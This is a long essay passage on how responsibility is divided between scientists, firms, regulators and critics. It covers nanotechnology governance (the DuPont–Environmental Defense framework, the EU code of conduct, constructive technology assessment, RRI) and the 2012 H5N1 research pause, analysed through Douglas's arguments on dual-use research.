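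The respondents made nanotechnology sound ordinary. "We are a chemical company, so why the question?" said one, who described it as a natural step towards controlling materials at a smaller scale. The respondent from the food and drinks company said it was already in the food chain. Those from the semiconductor industry saw it as a continuation of microelectronics, in which components had been shrinking for decades. All the respondents agreed that responsible innovation was part of normal company policy.

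When the interviewers then asked about calls for a ban, respondents outside the semiconductor companies began to describe nanotechnology as revolutionary. The chemical company's respondent talked about medicines that would be released at the right place in the body without side-effects. The conglomerate's respondent said that a moratorium would slow the development of solar cells when climate change was the greatest threat to humanity, and would also hold back ways of preserving food for hungry regions. Making Bond's argument on a smaller scale, he thought a moratorium on commercial development might itself be "ethically questionable".

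Swierstra and Rip had described promoters who first call a technology revolutionary and then retreat to calling it business as usual. Shelley-Egan's respondents moved in the opposite direction, from ordinary to revolutionary. She attributes this to what was at stake, since people call the technology ordinary to avoid alarming anyone and revolutionary when they need to justify being allowed to continue. The semiconductor companies fit this explanation. They thought the public's worries had little to do with them, so they had nothing to defend.

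The respondents may have been consistent, since the first questions were about their own company's work, which may well have been routine, and the later one was about stopping a whole field. A slightly better coating can be ordinary chemistry and still matter a great deal for solar power. The problem arises when a company uses each description to escape a different obligation. The world would lose little from a pause if nanotechnology is ordinary, and the company can hardly assume that the existing rules and its normal policy will be enough if it is revolutionary.

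Critics also use the language of revolution. At a policy seminar, Shelley-Egan heard an industry representative call nanotechnology a revolution in the quality of life rather than an industrial revolution. The next speaker, a campaigner who wanted a moratorium, called it "a major industrial revolution", presumably alluding to the smoke and child labour of the first one.

The interviewers also asked about the critics. Few answers were simply hostile. One respondent said that campaign groups were "entitled to their position" even when they called for a moratorium. Another thought it "a very good thing" that people were watching developments and asking critical questions, but believed that only "very political" groups would demand a ban before enough was known. Shelley-Egan reads this as a distinction between good groups and bad ones. Other respondents accused the groups of agitation, bad faith,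 spreading misleading information, and treating very different technologies as one.

Some of these complaints may have been fair, since the ETC Group did combine its worries about sunscreen with those about molecular machines. But the distinction between good and bad groups is convenient for industry, because a group counts as good if it asks questions that help everyone balance opportunities and risks, and as bad if it tries to stop something. The respondents welcomed critics as selectors, but mostly on the condition that they would not reject anything.

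### What scientists said, and what the public said

Shelley-Egan's interviews were part of DEEPEN, a project funded by the European Commission that ran from 2006 to 2009 at universities in Britain, Germany, Portugal and the Netherlands. Davies and colleagues wrote up its lessons for policy. The researchers studied scientists, industrialists and policymakers by reading documents, sitting in on meetings and doing interviews, then looked for the moral arguments these people used to justify what they did.

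Research among nanotechnology scientists, firms and officials found that ethics was rarely a main concern. People justified their positions by their roles, so their discussions often looked like role play. The standard view was that scientists do science, while society and ethicists deal with its implications. Scientists felt responsible for training good students and making sensible promises, but found it hard to connect the word "responsibility" with their own research. They tended to see progress as plainly good and ethics as a brake on it.

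The project's researchers then discussed the technology with members of the public, in six groups of six to eight people in Britain and four groups in Portugal. They chose people who already had something in common, such as membership of a church, concern for the environment, enthusiasm for technology, or involvement in a patients' organisation. Each group met one evening for about three hours to discuss technology in their lives and some material about nanotechnology. It then spent a Saturday with another group, and each acted out a future that worried it. The researchers took this method partly from the Brazilian dramatist Augusto Boal and hoped it would bring out moral reactions that people do not normally put into words.

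Davies and colleagues found five familiar stories behind what people said:

- "Be careful what you wish for": getting exactly what we want may turn out badly.
- "Opening Pandora's box": meddling with some things releases evils that nobody can put back.
- "Messing with nature": technology disturbs boundaries that matter, such as the one between living and non-living things.
- "Kept in the dark": powerful people make the decisions and ordinary people find out later.
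- "The rich get richer and the poor get poorer": the benefits go to those who already have most.

All five contradict the promoters' story that technical progress leads to a better society. They also go well beyond side-effects. A toxicologist can find out whether a particle inflames the lungs, but not whether people will be glad they got what they wished for. The participants raised the questions about justice and the good life that Swierstra and Rip say promoters set aside.

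Surveys nevertheless found the European public cautiously enthusiastic about nanotechnology, and Davies and colleagues stress that their participants were neither for nor against it but saw good and bad as mixed together. The British groups had fewer than fifty members, whom the researchers had chosen for their commitments, and asking people to stage a worrying future is likely to produce dramatic stories. The stories are also so general that they would fit almost any technology. Nordmann and Macnaghten (2010), in *Engaging Narratives and the Limits of Lay Ethics*, reply that a concern can be relevant to nanotechnology without being unique to it. That seems right, but it gives a policymaker little idea of what to do differently about, say, a particular coating.

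The industry interviews should be read with the same caution. Five companies are too few to show how common an attitude is, and all five were large multinationals. A start-up whose only product is a nanoparticle might answer very differently. Respondents may also have been giving a visiting researcher their company's official position. Still, a small sample can show that an argument exists and how it works, and Bond and the conglomerate's respondent separately reached nearly the same defence. The finding that scientists leave ethics to others rests on a broader set of sources, but the researchers were already looking for patterns of this kind.

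### Did the division work?

The usual defence of the division is that it lets people concentrate on what they are good at, and that somebody still asks the awkward questions. In nanotechnology, the ETC Group did so in 2002, when it raised concerns about nanoparticles, and within about two years governments were taking them seriously. Asking such questions then became a profession. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, recalls that research on the ethical, legal and social side of nanotechnology barely existed before 2003. Five years later it had a journal, a professional society and a place in many research institutions.

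The mutual ignorance that Nordmann noted counts against this. Particle safety depended on details that few outsiders knew, and outsiders focused on nano-robots while companies put new materials on the market. People who knew little about the laboratory had to rely on promoters' often extravagant predictions to decide what to worry about. Scientists could assume that regulators were checking the particles when, as the ETC Group had pointed out, they often were not.

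Developers' ignorance matters because of timing. Swierstra and Rip report that researchers at Philips were working on devices for running diagnostic tests outside the laboratory, which might change what doctors and patients are each responsible for. When asked about this, the researchers said that it was not their business and that others should look into it later. By then the design might have been settled, a problem Schot and Rip also saw with government bodies whose only task is control. Swierstra and Rip use the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase "organised irresponsibility" for the result, in which each person behaves reasonably within a role but nobody deals with the problem while that is still easy.

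The two sides did communicate, but Nordmann is unimpressed by how they did so. Ethicists drew up lists of safety and social issues, and inviting a philosopher to a nanotechnology conference sometimes took the place of involving society at large. In *Design Choices in the Nanoworld*, Nordmann criticises a trade association's slogan, "It's a nano world, let's make it a better place". Under this slogan, outsiders may help to improve the nano world but not question whether to enter it.

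Much of the enthusiasm for ethics came with this condition. *Which Focus for an Ethics in Nanotechnology Laboratories?* traces the growth of ethics in nanotechnology research to a 2003 warning that nanotechnology risked "derailing" if the study of its implications did not catch up. In line with Rip's concentric view, the 2007 government speech listed public attitudes among the possible barriers to commercialisation, along with capital and technical standards.

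The division therefore worked fairly well for particle toxicity, a harm that everyone recognised, that laboratories could study and that might cost insurers money. It worked badly for the questions of who needed the products and who would benefit, even though members of the public readily raised them when asked. Ethicists could write about those questions and campaigners could protest, but neither had any say over what a company developed. By the middle of the decade some of those involved had begun to try other arrangements, including codes of conduct and a partnership between the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense.

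## Nanotechnology: four attempts to share responsibility differently

In 2004 Environmental Defense, one of the largest environmental groups in the United States, asked the chemical company DuPont to help it write a method for judging the risks of nanomaterials. Under the usual division of moral labour, DuPont would have made the materials, regulators would have checked them, and campaigners would have raised objections. But regulators were checking little, and governments wanted better evidence that existing chemicals laws were inadequate before changing them.

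The partnership was one of four attempts in these years to divide the work differently. The European Commission wrote a code of conduct for researchers, and social scientists organised workshops where developers could meet their critics. Other social scientists went into laboratories to discuss decisions with researchers while the researchers were making them.

### DuPont and Environmental Defense

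Environmental Defense was an unusual campaign group. Scientists had founded it in 1967, and it often worked with companies because it thought they would do more for the environment if they had a business reason to. DuPont had such a reason. Linda Fisher, its chief sustainability officer, believed that industry had talked too little with campaign groups about biotechnology and that public acceptance had suffered. In a joint article in the Wall Street Journal in 2005, the heads of the two organisations gave the older example of chlorofluorocarbons, non-toxic chemicals invented in 1928 that became the standard refrigerants. Decades passed before anyone realised that they were destroying the ozone layer.

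Krabbenborg (2020), in *Deliberation on the risks of nanoscale materials*, reconstructed the partnership by interviewing both project leaders and members of DuPont's team after it had ended. DuPont's staff at first doubted that campaigners would understand the science, so the two sides held preliminary meetings, which one staff member called a "period of courtship". Another had expected Environmental Defense to be more political than scientific, but soon dropped that view.

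Environmental Defense then signed a non-disclosure agreement, and DuPont let it into its laboratories and gave it information about actual production processes. Outside assessors seldom get this much access to a product still in development. Small joint teams worked on ecology, workplace safety and human health. Now and then the teams went to a cottage owned by DuPont to "work and play together". Environmental Defense paid its own expenses so that nobody could accuse it of being bought.

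Environmental Defense (2007) announced the result, the Nano Risk Framework, on 21 June 2007, and offered it to companies of any size, regulators and universities. It has six steps. The user describes the material and its intended use, then gathers information about its properties, its hazards and people's likely exposure to it, from manufacture to disposal. The user then evaluates the risks, chooses ways to manage them, decides whether to go ahead and records the reasons, and reviews the decision as new information comes in. If important data are missing, the user has to obtain them or assume a reasonable worst case, which partly reverses the usual burden of proof.

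DuPont tried the framework on three materials: a titanium dioxide additive that protects plastics from sunlight, carbon nanotubes for strengthening plastics, and tiny iron particles for cleaning polluted ground. In the third case, it postponed development because too much was unknown about how the particles might affect the environment. According to Trellis' *DuPont and Environmental Defense Address Nanotech Risks*, the company also made the framework part of its mandatory process for checking products.

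In April 2007, two months before the final version of the framework came out, the Civil Society-Labor Coalition, made up of campaign groups and trade unions, rejected the proposal as "fundamentally flawed" in *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007). Gale, in *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*, counted 20 member organisations, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the United Steelworkers. In the text posted by the ETC Group, the coalition called the proposal "at best, a public relations campaign". At worst, it feared, the framework would set a precedent for governments to hand policy decisions to industry. The signatories argued that companies had often used voluntary rules to delay binding ones. They had refused to take part, even as sceptics, because they expected the partners to use their participation to make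 the framework look legitimate.

DuPont's postponement of the iron particles is hard to reconcile with the charge that its framework was public relations. A company that only wanted a better image could have written a framework that never delayed a product. One postponed product isn't much evidence, and DuPont may also have had commercial doubts about it, but there is even less evidence for most voluntary schemes.

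The coalition's worry about binding rules seems stronger to me than its charge of public relations, given what the framework could not do.

The voluntary framework did not bind DuPont's competitors, and careless companies were the least likely to follow it. DuPont said that it hoped to help governments write good rules and that the framework was no substitute for regulation. Both sides could therefore claim to want regulation, but they disagreed about whether a company's voluntary work would hasten or delay it.

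The coalition also wanted a discussion of nanotechnology's wider effects on society, which the framework left out. Some people who commented on the draft complained that it ignored privacy, social equity and economic development. The partners replied that these issues mattered but that their own expertise was in health, safety and the environment, so others should deal with them. This repeated the old division of moral labour, except that a campaign group was now on the developer's side. The partners had agreed limits even on safety. A vice president of Environmental Defense told Krabbenborg that the partners had argued over every point within the framework, but that the group could not suddenly bring up how DuPont tested its other chemicals.

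Some people in industry also complained of being left out. A former employee of the chemical company Evonik said that colleagues would have liked to join the deliberations, and that being invited to comment on a finished document felt like a way of legitimising it. He also thought the framework contained little new. Still, he gave the partners great credit, because nobody had written such a detailed guide to doing the job properly in the thirty years that the American chemicals law had existed.

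DuPont had accepted a duty to assess its materials before any regulator required it. As a campaign group, Environmental Defense had taken a greater risk by sharing responsibility for DuPont's judgments. If a material that passed the framework later hurt people, the group could hardly criticise DuPont as an outsider. Many campaign groups avoid such partnerships for this reason.

The framework lasted longer than the partnership. EDF and DuPont's *Environmental Defense Fund and DuPont Expand Global Accessibility of Nano Risk Framework* announced translations into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and in 2011 the International Organization for Standardization drew on the framework for a technical report about evaluating the risks of nanomaterials. It is hard to tell how many other companies used it, because they did not have to report it. Krabbenborg wrote in 2020, however, that chemical companies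 still rarely worked with campaign groups at such an early stage. DuPont's team was open to more collaborations, perhaps even with Greenpeace, if the groups would "leave the politics outside". A spokesperson for a Dutch chemical firm said that the firm would also like a partnership, but that Dutch groups did not know enough.

### The European code of conduct

The European Commission's code of conduct for nanotechnology research, issued in February 2008, went well beyond safety. The idea came from an international meeting in 2004 on the responsible development of nanotechnology. The code was a recommendation with no legal force, and the Commission asked member states to encourage universities, funding bodies and companies to adopt it.

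Some of its guidelines were quite specific. For example, researchers were to avoid work that put nano-objects into food, toys or cosmetics until studies of long-term safety were available. Others were very broad, such as the call for a "general culture of responsibility" in view of challenges and opportunities "that we cannot at present foresee". An American review of 2006 had been more modest, describing responsible development as maximising the technology's benefits and minimising its harms.

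A code with no penalties can still affect behaviour, because outsiders can quote it. The American philosopher John Dewey used "public" to mean people who are affected by something others do and who organise to deal with it. On this view, a group becomes a public when its members notice that they share a problem, so a developer has no ready-made public to consult.

Suppose a university adopts the code and one of its laboratories then starts adding nanoparticles to baby food. Before the code, worried parents could only say that they disliked the research, and the university could answer that safety was the regulator's business. Now they can point to a guideline that the university accepted and ask why the laboratory is ignoring it. The university may have a good answer, but it can no longer say that the question is not its concern. The laboratory now owes an explanation to parents, journalists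 and unions, even if they had no previous connection to it.

Firms understandably disliked the broad wording. A firm can show that it has tested a particle for toxicity, but not that it has a sufficient culture of responsibility, and it cannot predict how critics will interpret that phrase in ten years. The code's rule that researchers remain accountable for effects on future generations, to which Richard Jones objected, has the same problem. Firms that sign a voluntary code also expose themselves to complaints that competitors who don't sign can avoid. A firm that refuses to sign may therefore be taking the promise more seriously than one that signs without thinking.

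Chemical companies preferred to write their own nanotechnology codes. They had long experience with the Responsible Care programme and thought they could satisfy the public. Electronics companies had other priorities, and many firms working on nanotechnology in biology and medicine were mainly trying to survive. Critics can still quote a code that a company writes for itself, although the company chooses the wording.

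The Commission gave researchers and their employers new duties but left the checking to outsiders.

### Constructive technology assessment

Constructive technology assessment brings developers and critics together to try to influence a technology's design while it can still change. Dutch researchers and officials developed it in the 1980s as a remedy for the split between government bodies that promote technology and those that control it. *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) contrasts it with ordinary technology assessment, which advises policymakers on what to do about a technology that somebody has already designed.

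Schot illustrates the difference with car makers, who invite drivers to try a new model and then ask them about its comfort, speed and acceleration. Unsurprisingly, they learn that drivers want more of all three. They do not ask what problems people have in getting about, so they do not hear suggestions such as a better bus service. At the other extreme, residents of the Dutch city of Groningen held four workshops on traffic congestion in 1995 without the traffic engineers. The residents came up with several new and feasible schemes, but Schot objected that residents and engineers have to learn from each other.

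Schot proposes three criteria for judging such an exercise. Participants should anticipate social effects, and keep doing so as the design changes. They should be reflexive, by which he means recognising that a technical choice is also a choice about how people will live. They should also learn, users about what they want and developers about what is possible. None of the criteria requires a particular outcome, such as less pollution or more privacy. Schot accepts that the outcome is uncertain, and expects that a broader process will eventually produce technologies that more people find acceptable.

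Nanotechnology made the method harder to apply, because there was often no design to discuss. NanoNed, a Dutch research programme, paid for social scientists to work on the problem, and they organised almost twenty workshops. They followed Garud and Ahlstrom's idea that insiders and outsiders need occasions to probe each other's views, and gave participants written scenarios so that there was something specific to argue about.

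The food packaging case shows how they prepared and ran such an event. The organiser, Haico te Kulve, first had to find out what was delaying the technology. Organisers did this by visiting laboratories, going to conferences and sitting in on planning meetings, often for months. Te Kulve found a waiting game. Producers and retailers would not invest because they did not know how consumers would react or what regulators would demand, which nobody would find out until someone invested.

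He then wrote three scenarios, each of which began with somebody trying to break the deadlock:

- In "Only a little nano", university and industry researchers work together but produce only a few niche applications, and the grand promises fade.
- In "Regulation helps", worries about health lead small companies to leave the field, since strict rules would make development expensive. Large companies welcome the rules because they now know where they stand, and they proceed cautiously.
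- In "Thresholds are passed", a consortium persuades consumer organisations and risk researchers to join by offering them some influence over the products. Their presence makes the work look legitimate, more funding follows, and pharmaceutical companies become interested.

The organisers then invite both enactors and selectors, such as packaging researchers, food companies, regulators and consumer groups. They discuss the scenarios with a moderator, who asks what they would do in each situation and makes them respond to one another. A consumer group reading the third scenario, for instance, can see that joining a consortium might give it influence but also help to sell a product it has doubts about. In the workshop it can try out joining or refusing without committing itself. Afterwards the organisers interview the participants to find out what they took from the discussion.

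Other organisers varied the procedure. Rutger van Merkerk first gave participants information about the technology, then used interviews to build a separate scenario with each of them, and only then brought them together for what he called a multilogue.

The workshops did affect the conversation. In one on printed electronics, the researcher Alireza Parandian included a scenario in which tiny radio tags for security went through a cycle of hype and disappointment. The participants then discussed at length whether government measures could help a new technology fulfil its promises. In later interviews, participants in various workshops said they had learned something, but only a few had tried to use what they learned. Back at work, their research groups still wanted publications and their companies still had to compete. The workshops also went badly when participants had little at stake, which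 is a serious limitation for a method meant to be used early in a technology's development.

Some critics objected that the workshops were not democratic, since the organisers chose the participants and mostly invited people with a professional interest. Rip and his colleagues answered that they were trying to improve technology and make its development more thoughtful, and that people should not judge the workshops by a goal they did not have. This answer is fair, but it does not explain why anyone outside the room should accept the result. In France, researchers and local people had agreed on the design of a field trial of genetically modified vines, but opponents of genetic modification destroyed it five years later, in August 2010.

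A further difficulty is that technology developers, who wanted to know how society would react to their products, paid for many of the exercises. Organisers who depend on developers for access and money can come under pressure to help the products gain acceptance and to avoid awkward questions. The organisers knew this and tried to remain visitors to the world of nanotechnology rather than members of it.

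### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University wanted to reach researchers while they were making ordinary decisions at the bench, rather than take them away from their work for a day, as a workshop does. The US National Science Foundation funded his project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which was to send ten doctoral students into twenty laboratories, two per student.

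The student spent about twelve weeks in a laboratory and talked regularly with a researcher about the researcher's current decisions. The conversation followed four questions: what the decision was, what considerations bore on it, what the alternatives were, and what might come of each. For example, a chemist choosing a solvent may think only of price and yield until the student asks about alternatives, and may then realise that a less toxic solvent would work equally well. The student asks a question that the usual routine leaves out, before the choice is final, and does not tell the chemist to be more ethical.

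In *Engagement Agents in the Making*, Conley (2011) compared this approach with constructive technology assessment. A workshop organiser moves between laboratories, funding bodies and policymakers, whereas the visitor in Fisher's project works on site. Conley suggested that the experience could change the social scientists as well as the natural scientists.

The changes that Fisher and his colleagues reported were modest and practical, such as safer ways of working and some new technical ideas. This is to be expected, because a researcher can decide how to handle a material but usually not whether the world needs it. The method directly addresses the problem of the Philips researchers who thought that others should look into the social effects of their devices later. It gives such researchers a reason to consider those effects now, and someone to do it with. But funding rules, company strategy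 and competition for publications also shape laboratory research, and a doctoral student in the laboratory can do little about them.

It is also unclear how long such changes last after the visitor leaves. Unless researchers keep asking the four questions on their own, they have relied on the visitor for twelve weeks rather than taken on a duty they used to leave to others.

### RRI and the excuses it made possible

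All four attempts fit under what people later called responsible research and innovation (RRI). Rip helped introduce the phrase when he and his colleague Douglas Robinson used it for a workshop with nanotechnologists in December 2007, because they wanted to discuss more than risk. They had tried to organise a similar event half a year earlier but found hardly any interest. Stevienna de Saille, who later searched European Commission and other documents, found no earlier use of the phrase. Within a few years the Commission had made RRI part of Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, and scientists were putting the phrase into their grant applications.

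Rip regards RRI as a social innovation that changes who does what. It opened up the existing division of moral labour, since developers could no longer simply leave the effects of their work to governments and campaigners, but nobody had yet settled what should replace that arrangement. People used to ask whether a scientist or a firm was responsible. With RRI they ask whether the research is responsible, and can easily forget to ask who has to make it so.

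He worried about how the gap would be filled. One danger was that everyone would fall back on discussing risk, since toxicity already has experts, institutes and well-known past cases, while hardly anyone has the job of studying how a technology changes people's habits and values. This happened in the Netherlands. The Dutch government held a national dialogue on nanotechnology from 2009 to 2011 and wanted it to cover ethical and social questions as well as risk. The committee in charge funded thirty-five projects, including short stories by philosophers about devices that might change what people value in health care, and imaginary nano-products that designers made to find out what people would want to buy. Risk was still the main topic. The final report mentioned only a small part of what people had said, because the committee was more interested in how many citizens had taken part.

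Another danger was that the critics would not turn up. Rip mentions "engagement fatigue", the weariness of groups that receive too many invitations to attend meetings and comment on drafts.

NanoCap, a European project that ran from 2006 to 2009, tried to prepare such groups for the job. It brought together four environmental organisations, five trade unions and five universities. Most of the groups did not see nanotechnology as a pressing concern and joined because they were invited. They learned about the subject, wrote position papers and presented them at a closing event in the European Parliament. Representatives of science and industry attended but showed little interest in the groups' points until the moderator turned some of those points into questions for everyone. After this, a group might reasonably decide to spend its time on something else.

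Rip's third worry was that developers would use an early consultation as an excuse. This excuse confuses the two senses of responsibility. Consulting people is a way to meet a forward-looking duty to find out about possible harm, and a developer who did it sincerely deserves less blame if things go wrong. But it does not settle who must explain the harm or pay for it. If DuPont had consulted everyone it could think of and its iron particles had then poisoned a river, somebody would still have had to clean it up. The excuse also gives developers a reason to prefer consultations in which nobody says anything alarming.

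The Commission has since lost much of its interest in the label. Horizon 2020 had a separate programme for science and society, with RRI at its centre. Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, has no equivalent. Rip wrote in 2014 that RRI might fade as a policy fashion and leave some good practices behind, such as asking applicants for funding to describe the likely impact of their work.

The European Union eventually adopted binding rules on nanosafety. Since 2020, its main chemicals law has explicitly required companies to provide safety information about the nano-sized forms of the substances they register. The coalition of 2007 had wanted regulation urgently, and it took about thirteen years to get this part of it. Voluntary measures have kept growing too. In 2022 the European Commission recommended a framework for making chemicals and materials "safe and sustainable by design",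 under which developers consider hazards while they are still choosing what to make.

Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, describes Europe as moving from responsible development towards safe innovation. He finds that voluntary tools for governing nanotechnology have multiplied, and that uncertainty has grown with them. In his view, the disagreements about safety and progress are political, and more toolkits will not resolve them. The title refers to a commitment he thinks most of the parties now share, to pursue safety through further innovation. People who share it can argue about how to make a nanomaterial safe, but will find it hard to conclude that nobody should make it.

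## Bird flu research: may scientists leave misuse to regulators?

In 2011 two research teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo had each produced versions of the virus that spread between ferrets, and might therefore spread between people. They hoped the results would show health authorities what to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape, or that somebody might use the papers to make a weapon.

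Laboratory tests can show whether a nanoparticle is toxic, but not whether a stranger will misuse a published result. Scientists therefore have a respectable reason to leave misuse to governments and security agencies, which know more about it. Thomas Douglas examined this reasoning in a 2014 article, partly with the flu papers in mind. The article offers the best defence of the division of moral labour in science, along with two objections to it.

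### A sixty-day pause that lasted a year

The United States already had an expert panel for such cases, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. On its advice, the government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* on 20 December 2011 to print only the main conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports. The journals were willing to do so if a way was found to share the details with responsible scientists who needed them. Barash and Arnon later withheld the sequence of their botulinum toxin similarly. But the board gave its advice on the flu studies after the experiments were finished and the manuscripts had been submitted.

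On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits and to let governments consider what rules were needed. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), the chair of the advisory board had promoted the idea, which was partly modelled on a pause by genetic engineers in the 1970s. Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers also feared the government might stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, praised the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days.

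The pause applied to experiments but not to publication. In March, after the researchers revised their papers, the board changed its advice and supported publishing both, although its members were divided over Fouchier's. The details were public by June.

The experiments stayed on hold while governments reviewed their safety rules. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had finished these reviews and others nearly had. The reviews reached different conclusions. A Dutch commission still considered the enhanced level-three laboratory in Fouchier's original permit appropriate, while Canada's public health agency required level four, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that passes efficiently between people. The researchers had pointed out in *Flu researchers pause for thought*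 (2012), a release posted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that there was no way to test whether the ferret viruses belonged in that category.

Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. They would resume work only in countries with clear rules, which the United States, the largest funder of flu research, did not yet have (Los Angeles Times, *Controversial bird flu research to resume*). Kawaoka therefore had to wait, but Fouchier told KVPR (2013) that he had money from other sources and would probably restart within weeks. Tom Inglesby, who directed the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's biosecurity centre, objected that too many questions remained unanswered.

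WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) quotes the letter in which the scientists wrote that colleagues with official approval had "a public-health responsibility to resume this important work". They claimed a duty to produce the benefits and treated a government permit as settling the question of risk, which is fairly close to the habit Ravetz mocked in his aphorism about penicillin and the Bomb.

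The researchers deserve credit for the pause. They entered it voluntarily, although it delayed work they believed in, and kept to it for six times as long as they had promised. But it also left the people who wanted to do the research to decide when the public had discussed it enough. AI developers who pause their own work are in the same position.

### May anyone ignore misuse?

Douglas calls the scientists' predicament a *dual-use problem*. Such a problem arises when someone must decide whether to create or spread knowledge that people could use well or badly, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. One response is a *use assessment*, which means working out how people are likely to use the knowledge and judging, partly on that basis, whether one may proceed. Another is to remove the problem, for example by developing a protection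 against the misuse before publishing.

Many scientists have done neither and have denied that they had to. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that people who find something "technically sweet" pursue it and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. Douglas calls the view behind such remarks *scientific isolationism*.

Douglas begins with an extreme version, *full isolationism*, on which nobody, whether scientist, government or funding body, ever has to assess how people will use scientific knowledge. Few people would defend it, but he wants to find out whether any part of it is defensible.

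He argues against it by comparing knowledge with other useful and dangerous things. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider what a customer will do with the weapons. They would think the same of a company whose cleaning products could be turned into illegal drugs. Knowledge is also a tool, so anyone who wants to treat it differently needs a reason.

One possible reason for ignoring misuse is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas accepts that it may be, but this would be a good enough reason only if the value of knowledge outweighed practically everything else. A government that believed this would have to limit its spending on hospitals and schools to what helped science.

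Uncertainty is a better reason to leave misuse to regulators, since researchers often do not know what they will find, let alone what others will do with it. Douglas replies that they often know something. If a result offers a clear route to a weapon, and there is evidence that some group wants one, misuse is more likely. He compares researchers to a government deciding whether to let its arms industry supply rebels in a civil war. Nobody can foresee where the guns will be in ten years, but few would conclude that the government need not consider where they might end up.

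This leaves *restricted isolationism*, which exempts only individual researchers and research groups from assessing the uses of research. Governments, and perhaps the scientific community as a whole, still have to assess them. This view is much more reasonable, and is probably what most scientists mean when they say that applications are somebody else's business.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

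Restricted isolationists can argue that a lone scientist who holds back achieves nothing, because a competitor will soon publish the same result. The flu papers lend this some support. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories produced similar findings at about the same time, so Kawaoka's study would have existed even if Fouchier had abandoned his.

Douglas uses the pause as evidence for the opposite view. Any signatory could have broken it, and because none did, the research stopped for up to a year. A delay that long could give someone time to write new rules or develop a defence. He also says that even short delays may add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones.

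The pause is weaker evidence than Douglas suggests, because about forty scientists acted together, which shows little about what one of them could have done alone in 2011. If one scientist refuses alone, someone else may make the discovery, and the refusal may change only who gets the credit.

Douglas has another reply that does not depend on influence. Many people think they should limit their carbon emissions even though one person's emissions make no noticeable difference to the climate. One explanation is that we have reason not to join a group that together does wrong. A flu researcher might likewise have reason not to belong to a group whose combined work enables an attack. The reply works only if the group is doing wrong, and the researchers would deny that, since they believed stopping was the dangerous course. But to know who was right, they would need to assess the likely uses of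 their work, which is what Douglas wants them to do.

### The efficiency argument

Douglas thinks restricted isolationists do better to appeal to the division of moral labour. They can argue that if governments or expert bodies conduct the use assessments, scientists can do science within the limits those bodies set, and society may end up safer than if everyone tried to do both.

There are three reasons to expect this. Scientists and regulators would not both spend time assessing the same project. The assessors could combine scientific, security and ethical expertise, which few laboratories have. And a central body could assess a whole type of research once, instead of hundreds of laboratories each doing so.

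The argument has a model in John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls held that a society's main institutions should be responsible for keeping the distribution of wealth and opportunity fair. Individuals may then pursue their own aims, "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system the necessary corrections" are being made. For example, two firms can negotiate a price without asking whether it makes the country more equal, because taxation and public services are supposed to deal with that.

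Lawyers rely on a similar arrangement. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves the prosecutor, judge and jury to ensure that the verdict is just. Similarly, a shopkeeper may cut prices to drive a new competitor out of the market, which would be a nasty thing to do in most other settings. People usually justify this by saying that customers benefit from competition overall and that the government regulates its excesses.

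All three models depend on someone else doing the work that one party leaves out. A defence lawyer can be one-sided because a prosecutor argues the opposing case. When Fouchier and Kawaoka sent their manuscripts to the journals, nobody had the corresponding job of speaking for the people a misused virus might kill. The advisory board became involved late and could recommend changes but not order them.

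### When the other side does not do its part

Douglas first objects that the efficiency argument fails if regulators do not assess misuse. Regulation then offers neither economies of scale nor better-qualified assessors, so a scientist who ignores misuse is relying on an assessment that nobody is making.

Douglas thought this was often the situation in 2014. Research ethics committees mainly checked how scientists treated human subjects, and did not usually ask what others might do with the results. Work without human subjects often received no ethical review. Most funding bodies considered a project's good uses, but not its bad ones, when deciding whether to pay for it.

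American policy has since become much more elaborate, though not steadily more reliable. The government issued a policy on dual-use research in 2012. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it released two documents with new rules on 21 February 2013, within a month of the end of the flu pause. In 2014 it added a dual-use policy for research institutions and suspended funding for some *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. In 2017 it replaced the suspension with case-by-case review by a panel.

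Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that these measures failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. It says that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan during the suspension, and that the panel never vetted those experiments and reviewed only a handful in all. NIH officials have denied that the Wuhan work met the official definition. Even on their account, the arrangement was weak because the agency that funded the research also judged whether it needed outside review.

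In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the new policy, write that the government quickly rescinded it.

A scientist could hardly have spent these years "secure in the knowledge" that somebody was making the necessary corrections. Relying on a regulator in good conscience already takes a little moral labour, because the scientist has to find out whether the regulator is looking at this kind of work.

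But the objection does not show that scientists must do the regulators' job when regulators fail to do it, or that they could. A virologist has no intelligence reports about who is trying to build a weapon. The virologist can, however, ask for a review that nobody has required, and delay the work or withhold a detail until someone competent has looked at it.

### Rare cases of clear and severe risk

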